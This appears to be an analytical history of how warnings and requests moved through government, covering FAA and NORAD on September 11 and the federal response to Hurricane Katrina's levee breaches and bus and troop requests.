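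On December 25, Abdulmutallab boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Border officers had come across the embassy's warning during the flight and planned to question him when he landed.

The White House published a summary of its review in January 2010, which found that nobody had taken responsibility for following up the reports and connecting them. A failure to share information was not the main problem, since the analysts who needed it had been able to see it. Similarly, many people had read the old CIA cable about Hazmi, but nobody had taken it on as a case. In 2010, the National Counterterrorism Center set up a team of analysts called the Pursuit Group to follow up such fragmentary leads.

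## Air traffic control and air defense on the morning of September 11

By 8:00 on September 11, all nineteen hijackers had passed through airport security and boarded four airliners. Two agencies could still respond. The FAA's controllers tracked the planes, and NORAD's fighters could pursue them. The last plane crashed at 10:03, 109 minutes after the first hijacking began. NORAD learned of only one of the four hijackings before that plane crashed, and it had nine minutes to act.

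### The hijack protocol

Jones (2011), in *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history, traces the route that a request for fighters had to take:

1. The pilot tells a controller about the hijacking, either by radio or by setting the plane's transponder to code 7500. The transponder is a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude.
2. The controller tells a supervisor, and managers pass the news through a regional office to FAA headquarters.
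3. The hijack coordinator at headquarters asks the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's operations room, for an escort.
4. The Pentagon's operations room asks the office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
5. The approval goes down NORAD's chain of command to a regional sector, which sends up fighters.

The Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), in Rome, New York, was the air defense sector for all four flights. It could call on four fighters on alert, two at Otis on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia. The whole country had 14 on alert, compared with about 1,200 interceptors in 1960, when NORAD expected Soviet bombers.

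The fighters were only supposed to follow the hijacked plane from five miles behind, report anything unusual and help rescuers find it if it crashed. According to the 9/11 Commission, the protocol assumed that the plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a weapon.

These assumptions had held in 1993, the last time the two agencies handled a hijacking together. A man with a starter's pistol made a Lufthansa crew fly from Germany to New York. The White House at first opposed sending fighters, and it took more than six hours to get one behind the plane. But the flight was long, the pilot stayed at the controls, and the hijacker surrendered after landing.

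On September 11, the hijackers quickly killed or disabled the pilots, so nobody sent code 7500, the transponder code for a hijacking. They turned off the transponders on three planes and changed the code on the fourth. Without a transponder signal, a plane appears on radar as an unlabeled blip among thousands. Controllers had seen aircraft lose radio contact or drift off course before, and if a plane lost both radio and transponder, they suspected an equipment failure or a crash.

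### How much warning the military had

The times below for the attacks, the calls to NEADS and the crashes come from the 9/11 Commission. Jones gives the times when FAA staff recognized that a flight was in serious trouble.

| Flight | Hijackers attack | FAA staff recognize trouble | NEADS learns | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center, North Tower | 9 minutes |
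| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53–8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 8:56–9:00 | 9:34, but only that it is missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03, field in Pennsylvania | None |

FAA staff noticed trouble on each hijacked flight within about 13 minutes. Telling the military took about another 13 minutes for American 11, but more than half an hour for American 77 and United 93.

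### Boston's direct call

At 8:14, American 11 stopped answering the FAA's Boston Center, which controlled its airspace. At 8:25, the controller heard a hijacker tell the passengers not to move. The hijacker had probably pressed the wrong button and broadcast to the ground instead of the cabin. Boston's managers reported the hijacking up the chain. FAA headquarters knew of it by 8:32 but did not ask the Pentagon for fighters.

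Boston Center sought military help on its own initiative. At 8:34, Daniel Bueno, a supervisor who remembered that Otis Air National Guard Base had sent fighters to escort a hijacked plane in the 1980s, phoned an FAA facility at the base. A colleague reached the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) just before 8:38. The technician who answered asked if this was "real-world or exercise", because NEADS had an exercise planned for that morning. Colonel Robert Marr, the NEADS commander, ordered the Otis pilots to their planes and asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch. Arnold told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later". The pilots had heard about Bueno's call and were already suiting up when Marr's order came, which saved time.

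Without the direct call, the military would probably have had no warning of American 11 either. But the call also depended on luck. Boston's operations manager later doubted that his staff would have recognized a hijacking without the accidental broadcast.

The nine minutes were still too few for the fighters to reach New York before the crash. They took off at 8:53, six minutes after it, because NEADS had not known where to send them. Even if Boston had called at 8:25 and everything else had taken just as long, they would have left Otis at about 8:40 and had to average nearly 1,400 miles an hour to cover the 153 miles in time. The pilots also had no permission to shoot.

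### Three flights without warning

The New York controller handling American 11 and United 175 was still searching for American 11, which had already crashed. The controller took four minutes to notice that United 175's transponder code had changed. A manager then tried to alert the FAA's regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed.

The controller for American 77, in Indianapolis, had not heard about the other hijackings and thought the plane had crashed. At 9:08, Indianapolis Center asked an Air Force rescue unit to look for wreckage. The center reported the loss to its regional office a minute later, but the news took another 15 minutes to reach FAA headquarters. Meanwhile, the plane had turned around. For eight minutes, the radar software did not display it, and when it reappeared, the staff still searching were looking west. It flew east toward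 Washington undetected for 36 minutes. NEADS learned that it was missing only because its staff phoned the FAA about another plane and a manager happened to mention it.

The other plane was American 11. At 9:21, Boston Center had passed on a mistaken report from FAA headquarters that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. NEADS launched fighters from Langley to intercept it, but the order did not include a target or a distance, and the pilots followed a standard departure plan out over the Atlantic. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Boston's direct line to NEADS had carried both the morning's most useful warning and a serious false alarm.

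United 93 is the clearest case of bureaucratic delay. At 9:32, a controller at Cleveland Center heard a hijacker say there was a bomb on board, and FAA headquarters knew within two minutes. At 9:36, Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, which manages air traffic nationwide, replied that people well above them had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center asked headquarters if it wanted to think about fighters, and headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". The plane crashed while officials were still discussing whether to request them. Boston Center had already reached the military by phone that morning, so controllers in Cleveland could have acted sooner under a different rule.

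Senior officials at the FAA and the Defense Department also had no working connection to each other. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30, but according to the 9/11 Commission, none of the calls included the right people from both agencies before 10:00. The Pentagon's operators had equipment problems and trouble finding secure phone numbers for the FAA. An FAA representative did not join the Pentagon's call until 10:17, and he had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

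The passengers on United 93 moved much faster. They learned from phone calls that two planes had hit the World Trade Center, and one caller said they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked at 9:57 a.m., 29 minutes after the hijacking began.

### The shoot-down order

Before September 11, officials understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order pilots to shoot down an airliner. President Bush was visiting a school in Florida and then boarded Air Force One, where his calls to the White House kept cutting out. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had gone to help the injured outside the Pentagon. Vice President Dick Cheney reached the conference room of the White House shelter at about 9:58.

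| Time | How the order traveled |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The Secret Service begins warning the shelter about a plane approaching Washington. It is United 93, which crashes a minute later |
| 10:10–10:15 | A military aide asks Cheney for permission to engage the plane, and Cheney gives it |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays the authorization to the Pentagon |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms it |
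| 10:31 | Arnold has his staff send it to NEADS by instant message |
| After 10:31 | NEADS does not pass it to the pilots |

Cheney said he was relying on an earlier call in which Bush had approved shooting down hijacked planes. Bush also remembered such a call, but the 9/11 Commission found no written record of it. Cheney's chief of staff said Cheney decided "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". The order then took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS).

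Marr told the commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure how the pilots would or should carry it out. The pilots were told only to identify the type and tail number of any suspicious aircraft. At 10:39, Cheney assured Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and said he understood that they had already shot down a couple of planes.

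Other pilots did have permission to fire. A Secret Service agent, relaying instructions he understood to come from Cheney, asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland to protect the White House. The Guard commander told pilots who took off from 10:42 onward that they could decide when to shoot. Bush and Cheney later said they had not known about these fighters, and the commission found no evidence that anyone at NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning.

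The hesitation at NEADS did no harm, because the last hijacked plane had crashed by the time the order arrived. It may even have prevented a tragedy. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot it down, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. If there had been a fifth hijacked plane, though, the same hesitation could have been disastrous. NEADS needed someone to explain the order, and its superiors did not seem to know that it had not passed the order on.

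### Landing every aircraft

At 9:42, the FAA's Command Center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, its national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

Sliney did not need another agency's approval. His center could instruct every FAA facility, controllers were already talking to the pilots, and guiding planes to a landing was part of their normal work. A mistaken order would have been expensive, but much easier to undo than shooting down an airliner. Earlier that morning, at 9:25, the Command Center had also ordered a stop to all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so.

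The same center did much worse at warning pilots. At 9:07, Boston Center asked it to tell planes in the air to secure their cockpits, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that it did. Several FAA officials later said such warnings were the airlines' job. Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United Airlines, began warning his 16 transcontinental flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at about 9:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled pilot asked him to confirm it. If the FAA had sent a warning soon after Boston's request, the crew could have had around 20 minutes to prepare.

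Central control therefore helped only when the people in charge thought the decision was theirs. Sliney gave his order quickly once he heard about the Pentagon crash, but this was 39 minutes after the second crash in New York. By then, hijackers had seized all four planes.

### What the recordings corrected

In May 2003, NORAD officials told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and that of American 77 at 9:24. That would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77. But the hijackers did not attack United 93 until 9:28. Tapes and logs showed that the 9:24 report was about American 11, and that the Langley fighters had taken off to chase that plane, which had already crashed. No public timeline from the FAA or the Defense Department had mentioned that the fighters were sent after American 11.

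NORAD's commander accepted the 9/11 Commission's timeline in March 2004. Investigators played some of the recordings at the hearing where they presented the commission's *Staff Statement 17*. The full set became public seven years later, as Ross and Momtaz (2011) reported in *New 9/11 Tapes Show Desperate Search for Hijacked Planes*.

In *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, the Transportation Department's acting inspector general found no evidence that FAA officials had lied about the times (Zinser, 2006). An executive had taken the 9:24 time from a NEADS log without checking the tail number, which belonged to American 11. Zinser was more critical of the FAA's mistaken statement to the commission that the agency's Air Force liaison had joined a headquarters conference call immediately after the first crash. She had actually joined after the Pentagon was hit, and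 three executives learned of the error and did not correct it.

These mistakes made it harder to see what had gone wrong. The FAA gave the military no timely warning about three of the four flights, but the early accounts suggested that the warnings had come in time and that the fighters had been slow to respond.

### Could fighters have stopped United 93?

The 9/11 Commission doubted NORAD officials' claim that they would have shot down United 93 before it reached Washington. It estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23. NEADS learned of the hijacking at 10:07, so it would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission to shoot and pass the order to the Langley pilots. Those pilots did not know that the threat came from hijacked airliners, and their leader suspected a Russian missile attack. Shortly after 10:10, NEADS told them that they did not have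 permission to shoot. Authorization did not reach NEADS until 10:31.

The commission's argument is much stronger, since NORAD's claim relied on the mistaken 9:16 warning. But an earlier warning could have changed the outcome. If the Command Center had accepted Cleveland's offer at 9:36, NEADS would have had at least 37 minutes before the plane could reach Washington, and the Langley fighters, which arrived there at about 10:00, could plausibly have intercepted it. The pilots would still have needed permission to fire, and the commission thought NORAD's commanders were unlikely to have given it on their own.

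The government later tried to shorten both delays. The FAA set up the Domestic Events Network, an always-open phone line that connects the agencies responsible for securing American airspace. Zinser reports that the FAA also gave controllers new procedures for reporting suspicious aircraft on that line. According to CBS News, two designated Air Force generals could now also order a shoot-down, a power previously held only by the President and the Secretary of Defense.

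## How reports of the levee breaches reached Washington during Hurricane Katrina

Officials had days to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, compared with the minutes the FAA and NORAD had to respond on September 11. The storm came ashore early on Monday, August 29, 2005, and the National Weather Service reported a broken levee in New Orleans at 8:14 that morning. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, went to bed that night believing the levees had held, and the White House did not consider any breach confirmed until about 5:30 on Tuesday morning. These are New Orleans times, an hour behind Washington.

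### What officials knew before the storm

Most of metropolitan New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees and floodwalls that the Army Corps of Engineers designed for a moderate hurricane. A stronger storm could push water over the top of a levee, which engineers call overtopping, or break the levee. Flooding from overtopping stops once the storm surge falls, but water keeps pouring through a breach until it is level with the lake outside. A large breach therefore meant that everyone still in the city would have to leave.

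In 2004, FEMA sponsored an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which officials from every level of government planned for a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed 60,000 people. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the exercise assumed that water would come over the levees without breaking them. The resulting plans were still drafts when Katrina arrived. The Army Corps of Engineers had a plan for pumping out a flooded city that accounted for breaches, but *Overview*, which presents the conclusions of the Senate's investigation, found that no agency had a plan for responding to a breach. Officials still disagreed about who was responsible for emergency work on the levees. The local levee boards had no system to warn of a breach, and the main board called its patrols indoors as the weather worsened.

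The forecasts were good. Max Mayfield, director of the National Hurricane Center, phoned the governors of the threatened states the weekend before landfall, which he had done only once before in 33 years. Government Executive reported that when a senator later asked him when he had first become concerned for New Orleans, he answered "about 60 years ago". On Sunday, DHS analysts warned that a Category 4 storm would probably cause severe flooding or break the levees, leaving the city under water for weeks or months. The White House received their report before landfall.

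### The reports of August 29 and 30

The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington was supposed to gather reports from about 45 agencies and tell Chertoff and the White House what was happening. *Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate report, traces what the center received.

| Time | Report | Who had it in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:14 a.m. | The local Weather Service office reports a breach at the Industrial Canal | Unclear; its parent agency had a desk at the center |
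| 9:00 a.m. | A DHS adviser in New Orleans reports people trapped in attics | The center |
| 10:13 a.m. | Staff of the White House Homeland Security Council circulate news of a reported breach | White House staff |
| 10:41 a.m. | A Transportation Security Administration bulletin repeats the Weather Service's news | The center |
| About 11:00 a.m. | New Orleans officials hear that the 17th Street Canal levee has broken | FEMA headquarters |
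| After 11:00 a.m. | Governor Kathleen Blanco tells a video conference that she thinks no levee has broken | Chertoff, the center and a senior White House aide |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reports a breach | The center |
| 4:00 p.m. | The Weather Service's regional office reports two breaches | The center |
| 5:00 p.m. | The center's situation report says that early reports indicate no breach | Chertoff and the White House |
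| 6:35 p.m. | A bulletin from the center mentions a small breach at the 17th Street Canal | Officials on an email list |
| About 7:00 p.m. | A FEMA eyewitness phones his director and headquarters | FEMA |
| 9:30 p.m. | The center sends out the eyewitness's account | Officials on an email list; the White House receives it at 11:02 |
| Tuesday, 5:00 a.m. | The center's next situation report describes the breaches | The White House, by about 5:30 |

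Marty Bahamonde, a public affairs officer, was the only FEMA employee in New Orleans when the storm hit. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006), he said he was in the city's emergency center when a report of the 17th Street Canal breach came in. He passed it to FEMA headquarters, where people reacted with shock and disbelief. Late that afternoon, he saw the breach himself from a Coast Guard helicopter. Around 7 p.m., he told FEMA's director, Michael Brown, that water was pouring into the city. Brown asked no questions, thanked him and said he would call the White House. When a colleague phoned a few minutes later to ask how sure he was, because some people at FEMA doubted the need for a conference call, Bahamonde replied that he had "never been so sure of anything" in his life.

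*A Failure of Initiative* says the White House took 11 hours to treat this account as confirmed. That figure seems to mix New Orleans and Washington time, and the delay was probably about ten and a half hours. But White House staff had circulated news of a breach almost nine hours before Bahamonde's call, so confirmation took about 19 hours from then.

### What the storm cut off

The storm knocked out almost three million telephone lines, 38 emergency call centers and more than 1,000 cell towers, according to a statement by Senator George Voinovich printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2007). The Louisiana National Guard had to abandon its flooded operations center. The New Orleans police did not realize that water was entering the middle of the city until late Monday evening, when off-duty officers began calling from home. The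 Corps' district commander set out to inspect the damage at about 3 p.m. on Monday, but wind, debris and water forced him back, and he did not see the city from the air until Tuesday morning.

Some links to Washington still worked. Nine Coast Guard helicopters were flying over New Orleans by Monday evening. A larger Coast Guard plane could relay their radio traffic to a headquarters in St. Louis, which could connect it to a telephone line. A Coast Guard captain said his unit had taken Bahamonde up because it thought he could get the news to the White House faster than its own chain of command could. The loss of communications made details scarce and slowed repairs, but it explains little of the delay in Washington, because the first report of a breach had reached White House staff within two hours.

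### What the operations center counted as confirmation

Matthew Broderick, a retired Marine Corps general, ran the center. Broderick (2006), in *Statement of Brigadier General Matthew Broderick*, said its job was to "distill and confirm reports" and that it should not react to early or unconfirmed ones, which were almost always incomplete. The center also avoided disturbing field commanders during a crisis and relied on them to send information once the situation became clear.

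The center seems to have had no fixed standard for confirming reports. Officials later gave Senate investigators several reasons for discounting the reports of breaches. Broderick's deputy, Frank DiFalco, said Bahamonde's account came from public affairs, and asked what the engineers were saying. Broderick said flooding was normal after a hurricane. He also wanted to know whether the levees had broken or only overflowed, whether the city's pumps could keep up, and whether the Corps could quickly plug a gap. These were reasonable questions, but he could have told Chertoff about the reports while he looked for answers.

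The center's mistake also made later reports of breaches seem less credible. Broderick said the 6:35 p.m. bulletin would not have worried him, because the 5 p.m. situation report had found no breaches. Senate investigators could trace that finding only to Blanco's remark at the video conference, where she had said that her information was unconfirmed and the situation could change. Broderick demanded less evidence for good news, and took comfort from television pictures of people drinking in the French Quarter, which stands on higher ground than most of the city.

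The reporting schedule also caused delay. The center issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. FEMA had to submit its material three hours before each report, and its own staff had a deadline two hours before that, so FEMA's information was at least five hours old when published. But the schedule does not explain the error on Monday, because the center had received news of a breach before noon. The center also received the Weather Service's 4 p.m. report that day and copied passages from it into Tuesday's 5 a.m. situation report, so at least part of what the White House took as confirmation was 13 hours old.

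The center could send urgent bulletins between situation reports, but officials trusted the bulletins less than the reports and often did not read them. It emailed three on Monday evening describing breaches or widespread flooding. Chertoff did not use email. He later told senators that anyone with urgent news should phone the center because it could reach him at any hour, but nobody at the center phoned him about the bulletins or made sure that other senior officials had read them.

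Broderick's staff wrote plans for monitoring events such as the Super Bowl, but wrote none for Katrina. He assumed that Brown had enough people in Louisiana, so he did not send his own team. Neither he nor DiFalco knew that two DHS advisers in the state were already sending reports to the center.

DHS officials put much of the blame on Brown, who dealt directly with the White House and said that calling Chertoff "would have wasted my time". The Senate report calls his failure to pass on information inexcusable, but also notes that the center attributed nine of Monday's bulletins to FEMA, so information was still getting through despite Brown's silence.

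Broderick arrived at work at about 5 a.m. on Tuesday and soon realized the situation was serious, but he spent several more hours looking for details. Robert Stephan, who led the group of senior officials meant to advise Chertoff in a crisis, did not hear of confirmed breaches until about 10:30, and his group started work at about 1 p.m. Broderick told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that if key officials had not received the information, it was "my responsibility and my fault".

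Most of the delay in informing Chertoff came from passing on the news, because the office responsible for telling him doubted it. The delay was organizational, since the same staff could have phoned him on Monday morning with the messages they already had and said that several sources had reported a breach but nobody had yet checked.

### A failure of initiative or of preparation?

The 9/11 Commission had concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination. The House committee contrasted its own verdict with that finding in *A Failure of Initiative*, which argued that officials had imagined the Katrina disaster in detail and still waited for better information before acting. The committee criticized the operations center and the White House for discounting reports that turned out to be true.

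The Senate committee named four causes: officials neglected long-term warnings, they did too little or made bad decisions around landfall, the systems they relied on failed, and leaders at every level were ineffective. Like the House, it found that key officials had not understood the need to act on incomplete information, but it gave more weight to years of poor preparation.

The Senate's account seems to fit the operations center better. Broderick testified that he phoned a senior FEMA official on Monday to ask what was happening, and was told that FEMA reported once in the morning and once in the evening. But he had no plan for finding out what the people already in New Orleans could see. The House's phrase better describes Monday night, when the center had an eyewitness account of a flooded city and nobody made a call.

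DHS refused to give the Senate committee emails from the center's individual desks, so the center may have received warnings that the committee never saw.

### What acting on an unconfirmed report would have cost

Broderick and Stephan argued that early reports in a disaster are often wrong, as Blanco's statement about the levees was. Three days after the storm, the National Guard told FEMA staff at the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people were sheltering, that it had intelligence of a riot planned for noon. The senior FEMA official there pulled out all his staff, including the medical team, over Bahamonde's objections. FEMA lost track of conditions in the stadium and had to send in new teams.

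Checking a report can also produce the wrong answer. On Wednesday evening, television reporters described thousands of people stranded at the New Orleans Convention Center, but the operations center at first confused the building with the Superdome. On Thursday, Broderick sent an official to look. Broderick said the official reported that about 1,000 people were there with food and water, and found thousands only when he went back on Friday, but the official remembered it differently.

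The levee reports were much stronger evidence than the riot warning. The Weather Service, the Coast Guard and the New Orleans fire department had all reported breaches, and they disagreed mainly about how bad the flooding was. A false alarm would also have done less harm than pulling out the medical team, which took care away from sick people, because telling Chertoff about a possible breach required only a phone call. Looking for buses and boats would have taken more resources, and the House committee acknowledged that sending unrequested aid can waste millions of dollars or divert supplies from other places. But people were already trapped on roofs, so many of the boats would have been useful even if the levees had overflowed without breaking.

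Ken Rapuano, the White House's deputy homeland security adviser, told House investigators that confirming a breach would have changed nothing, because rescuers were already at work and nobody could repair the levees overnight. He was probably right about the repairs, but the House committee replied that a breach would force many more people from their homes. President Bush had phoned Blanco on Sunday to urge an evacuation, and the White House could have pressed for another after the storm. No federal official decided to find buses until Tuesday, when a FEMA official saw the water reach the Superdome.

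Faster reports might not have been enough. By Bahamonde's account, everyone in the city's emergency center knew about the 17th Street Canal breach within about half an hour. The water took about another 16 hours to reach the Superdome. Trucks kept bringing people there throughout Monday, although he believed drivers could have taken them a short distance over a bridge to Algiers, an unflooded part of the city.

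## Requests for aid, buses and troops after Hurricane Katrina

On Monday, the day Hurricane Katrina struck, Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana asked FEMA's director, Michael Brown, for 500 buses, and he agreed to send them. Large numbers of buses did not reach the Superdome until Thursday morning. Blanco also phoned President George W. Bush on Monday to ask for all the help he could give, and on Saturday he ordered 7,200 active-duty troops to Louisiana. Senior federal officials received both requests on the first day, so learning late that the levees had broken explains only part of the wait.

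### How a request becomes help

Emergency managers call request-driven aid a "pull" system. A bus for New Orleans had to go through five steps:

1. The city tells the state that it needs buses.
2. The state looks for its own and asks FEMA for the rest.
3. FEMA gives the Department of Transportation a "mission assignment", an instruction to do a job that FEMA will pay for.
4. The department calls its transport contractor, Landstar, which finds the buses.
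5. Drivers take the buses to a staging area outside the city and wait for someone to direct them in.

Military help involves more steps. The Pentagon treats FEMA's mission assignments as requests, because only the President or the Secretary of Defense can order troops to deploy. According to *Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate's Katrina report, military staff reviewed each request before the Secretary decided on it, using six criteria that included legality, cost and the effect on the forces' readiness.

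Relying on local requests works for most disasters because local officials usually know what they need and can ask for it. In New Orleans, they couldn't reliably do either. After learning of the levee breaks on Monday, Mayor Ray Nagin had his staff list the city's critical needs for a meeting with FEMA director Michael Brown. The list covered search and rescue, the Superdome, policing and communications, but not evacuation. By Tuesday, Nagin was telling the governor's office that buses were his first priority.

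Requests also got lost. *A Failure of Initiative* found that when state and local officials asked for supplies on conference calls, FEMA staff took no action because they assumed written requests would follow. Staff had to transfer each request by hand because the state and federal request-management systems were incompatible, according to *Overview*.

Some federal officials waited for a request even when they could see the need. On the Sunday before landfall, Patrick Rhode, FEMA's acting deputy director, emailed colleagues to ask whether the state or city had requested help with the evacuation. He noted that FEMA needed 72 hours' notice to help and no longer had that much time. Senate investigators found no sign that anyone followed up.

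### The annex for catastrophes

Federal officials did not have to wait for requests. The National Response Plan, which the government had adopted in December 2004, included a Catastrophic Incident Annex for disasters that overwhelm the people who would normally ask for help. The annex allowed for the possibility that nobody would have a reliable picture of the damage for 24 to 48 hours or longer, so federal agencies would start sending people and supplies before anyone had assessed the needs. Emergency managers call this a "push" system. The agencies would still coordinate with the state, which would remain in charge of its own response.

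When Hurricane Iniki hit the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992, thirteen years before Katrina, FEMA sent supplies without waiting for local officials to request them. Congressional auditors contrasted this with the slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida that same year.

Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, could have invoked the annex for Katrina but never did. DHS later said it had thought the annex applied only to events with little or no notice. The House committee pointed out that the text says only that a catastrophe *may* come with little warning. DHS's interpretation also had the odd effect of ruling out automatic help in the disasters that gave officials the most time to organize it.

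Officials were still working out details of the policy when Katrina struck, according to *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, another chapter of the Senate report. Nobody had properly practiced using the annex, and most federal staff had trained only to provide aid on request.

The annex would have mattered mainly as a signal that staff could act without being asked. Without it, individual officials decided for themselves, over several days, to start sending help. William Lokey, FEMA's coordinator in Louisiana, said his team used helicopters to take food and water to stranded people. FEMA also hired more than 100 ambulances to move hospital patients. The state had not requested either. Jeff Smith, a senior Louisiana emergency official, called not invoking the annex the biggest single federal failure, and believed that using it would have brought troops and supplies days earlier. But he had a reason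 to blame the federal government, and the House committee doubted that the annex would have had that effect.

### The buses for the Superdome

Officials had known for years that at least 100,000 people in New Orleans would have no way to leave. At a planning workshop in late July 2005, they discussed the need to arrange at least 600 buses and 1,200 drivers before a storm. One FEMA official suggested that the city would need 5,000 buses a day.

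The participants left with different ideas about who would provide the buses. The head of the Louisiana National Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, testified that FEMA had accepted responsibility for the evacuation. A FEMA official said the agency would provide buses if the state or city requested them. Another FEMA official remembered state officials telling him they did not need help with evacuation.

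| Date | What happened to the buses |
|---|---|
| August 26–29 | A FEMA official warns the Transportation Department that it may need 1,000 to 2,000 buses; Landstar checks availability, but nobody orders any |
| Monday, August 29 | Blanco asks Brown for 500 buses and he agrees |
| Tuesday, August 30 | None arrive; Blanco asks again and Brown agrees again |
| Wednesday, August 31, 1:45 a.m. | FEMA asks the Transportation Department for 455 buses |
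| Wednesday, about 6:30 a.m. | The first bus reaches the staging area in LaPlace, outside New Orleans |
| Wednesday evening | A few buses begin picking people up in the city |
| Thursday, September 1, morning | Large numbers arrive near the Superdome |
| Saturday, September 3 | Buses, helicopters and a ferry evacuate 19,000 people from the Convention Center |

The most damaging delay was the 36 hours between Brown's first promise of buses and FEMA's order for them. Brown could not explain this delay to the Senate committee. The House committee found that no federal official decided to get buses until Tuesday, which fits this account if Brown never instructed his staff to act on his promise. The first bus reached the staging area less than five hours after FEMA placed the order. If FEMA had ordered the buses as soon as Brown agreed, and everything else had taken just as long, large numbers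 would have arrived on Tuesday evening.

Smith said "some bean counter" at FEMA headquarters cut the order from 500 buses to 455 after deciding that 500 was too many for the number of people left in the city. The state and federal governments eventually sent about 2,000 buses.

The evacuees also needed somewhere to go. On Tuesday night, FEMA still reported that nobody had identified a destination for the people in the Superdome. Blanco told her social services secretary to find shelter for 25,000 people by 6 a.m., and on Wednesday morning Governor Rick Perry of Texas agreed to open the Houston Astrodome. If buses had arrived on Tuesday evening, they might have had to wait overnight, although ordering them earlier could have made officials look for shelter sooner.

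The state and city had missed chances of their own. In April 2005, Johnny Bradberry, Louisiana's transportation secretary, signed a plan that made his department responsible for evacuation transport. He thought his department was wrong for the job because it had no buses or drivers, but the Senate committee found no evidence that he told anyone outside it. He later conceded that the department could have hired buses from private companies.

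As many as 200 city buses sat on high ground at the Poland Street Wharf in New Orleans, and the road to them stayed open throughout the crisis. The transit authority never told city officials, who thought the buses had flooded. On Sunday, a federal transportation official had emailed DHS's operations center that the buses were moving to the docks. No one tried to get drivers to them until Thursday, when a transit official from Baton Rouge learned of the buses and immediately sent drivers.

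*A New York Times analysis dissects what went wrong last week*, in the Jackson Free Press, describes Blanco bursting into the state's emergency center on the third night. She recalled shouting, "Does anybody in this building know anything about buses?"

Phil Parr, the FEMA official at the Superdome, had prepared an evacuation plan with the Louisiana National Guard by Wednesday morning. But Blanco had separately asked the military for help, and Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who commanded the active-duty forces on the Gulf Coast, went ahead with a different plan. Parr said the change delayed the evacuation by another 24 hours.

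### Who would command the troops?

Blanco commanded the Louisiana National Guard, and President Bush commanded the active-duty forces. Bush could also take command of the Guard by "federalizing" it. Blanco opposed this because federalized troops could lose their power to enforce the law unless Bush invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops to restore order.

At first, how to request troops was a bigger problem than who would command them. By Tuesday evening, Louisiana could request troops through the interstate compact, FEMA, Honoré or the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon office that works with the state Guards. These four channels were poorly coordinated, and Blanco was also appealing directly to the White House. She asked for 40,000 troops but did not say clearly what they should do, or whether she wanted Guard or active-duty soldiers. She later told senators she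 had wanted both.

When Honoré arrived at the Superdome on Wednesday morning, Louisiana officers expected a large force to follow, but he had brought only a small staff. He thought the search and rescue effort needed helicopters and the evacuation needed buses, and he advised against sending more active-duty ground troops because thousands of Guard troops were already on their way. Yet on Thursday he urged a Marine commander to come as fast as possible with helicopters and troops. The Senate committee could not fully reconcile the two positions.

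The word "federalize" added to the confusion. On Wednesday, Lokey told Brown they needed to federalize the response or bring in a massive military force. He later admitted he did not know exactly what he meant by "federalize." Brown urged the White House to put the Guard under active-duty command. That afternoon, Blanco phoned Bush to say she wanted federal troops but not federalization.

| Day | Guard troops in Louisiana | Decisions about active-duty troops |
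|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 30 | 5,982 | Blanco tells Landreneau to ask for all available help |
| Wednesday, August 31 | 6,467 | At 8:40 p.m., the Army puts two divisions on alert |
| Thursday, September 1 | 8,359 | Honoré advises that Guard troops are sufficient |
| Friday, September 2 | 12,224 | Bush and Blanco discuss command aboard Air Force One; at 11:32 p.m., the White House faxes her a proposal |
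| Saturday, September 3 | 17,414 | Blanco rejects it at 8:56 a.m.; Bush announces the deployment at 11:00 a.m. |

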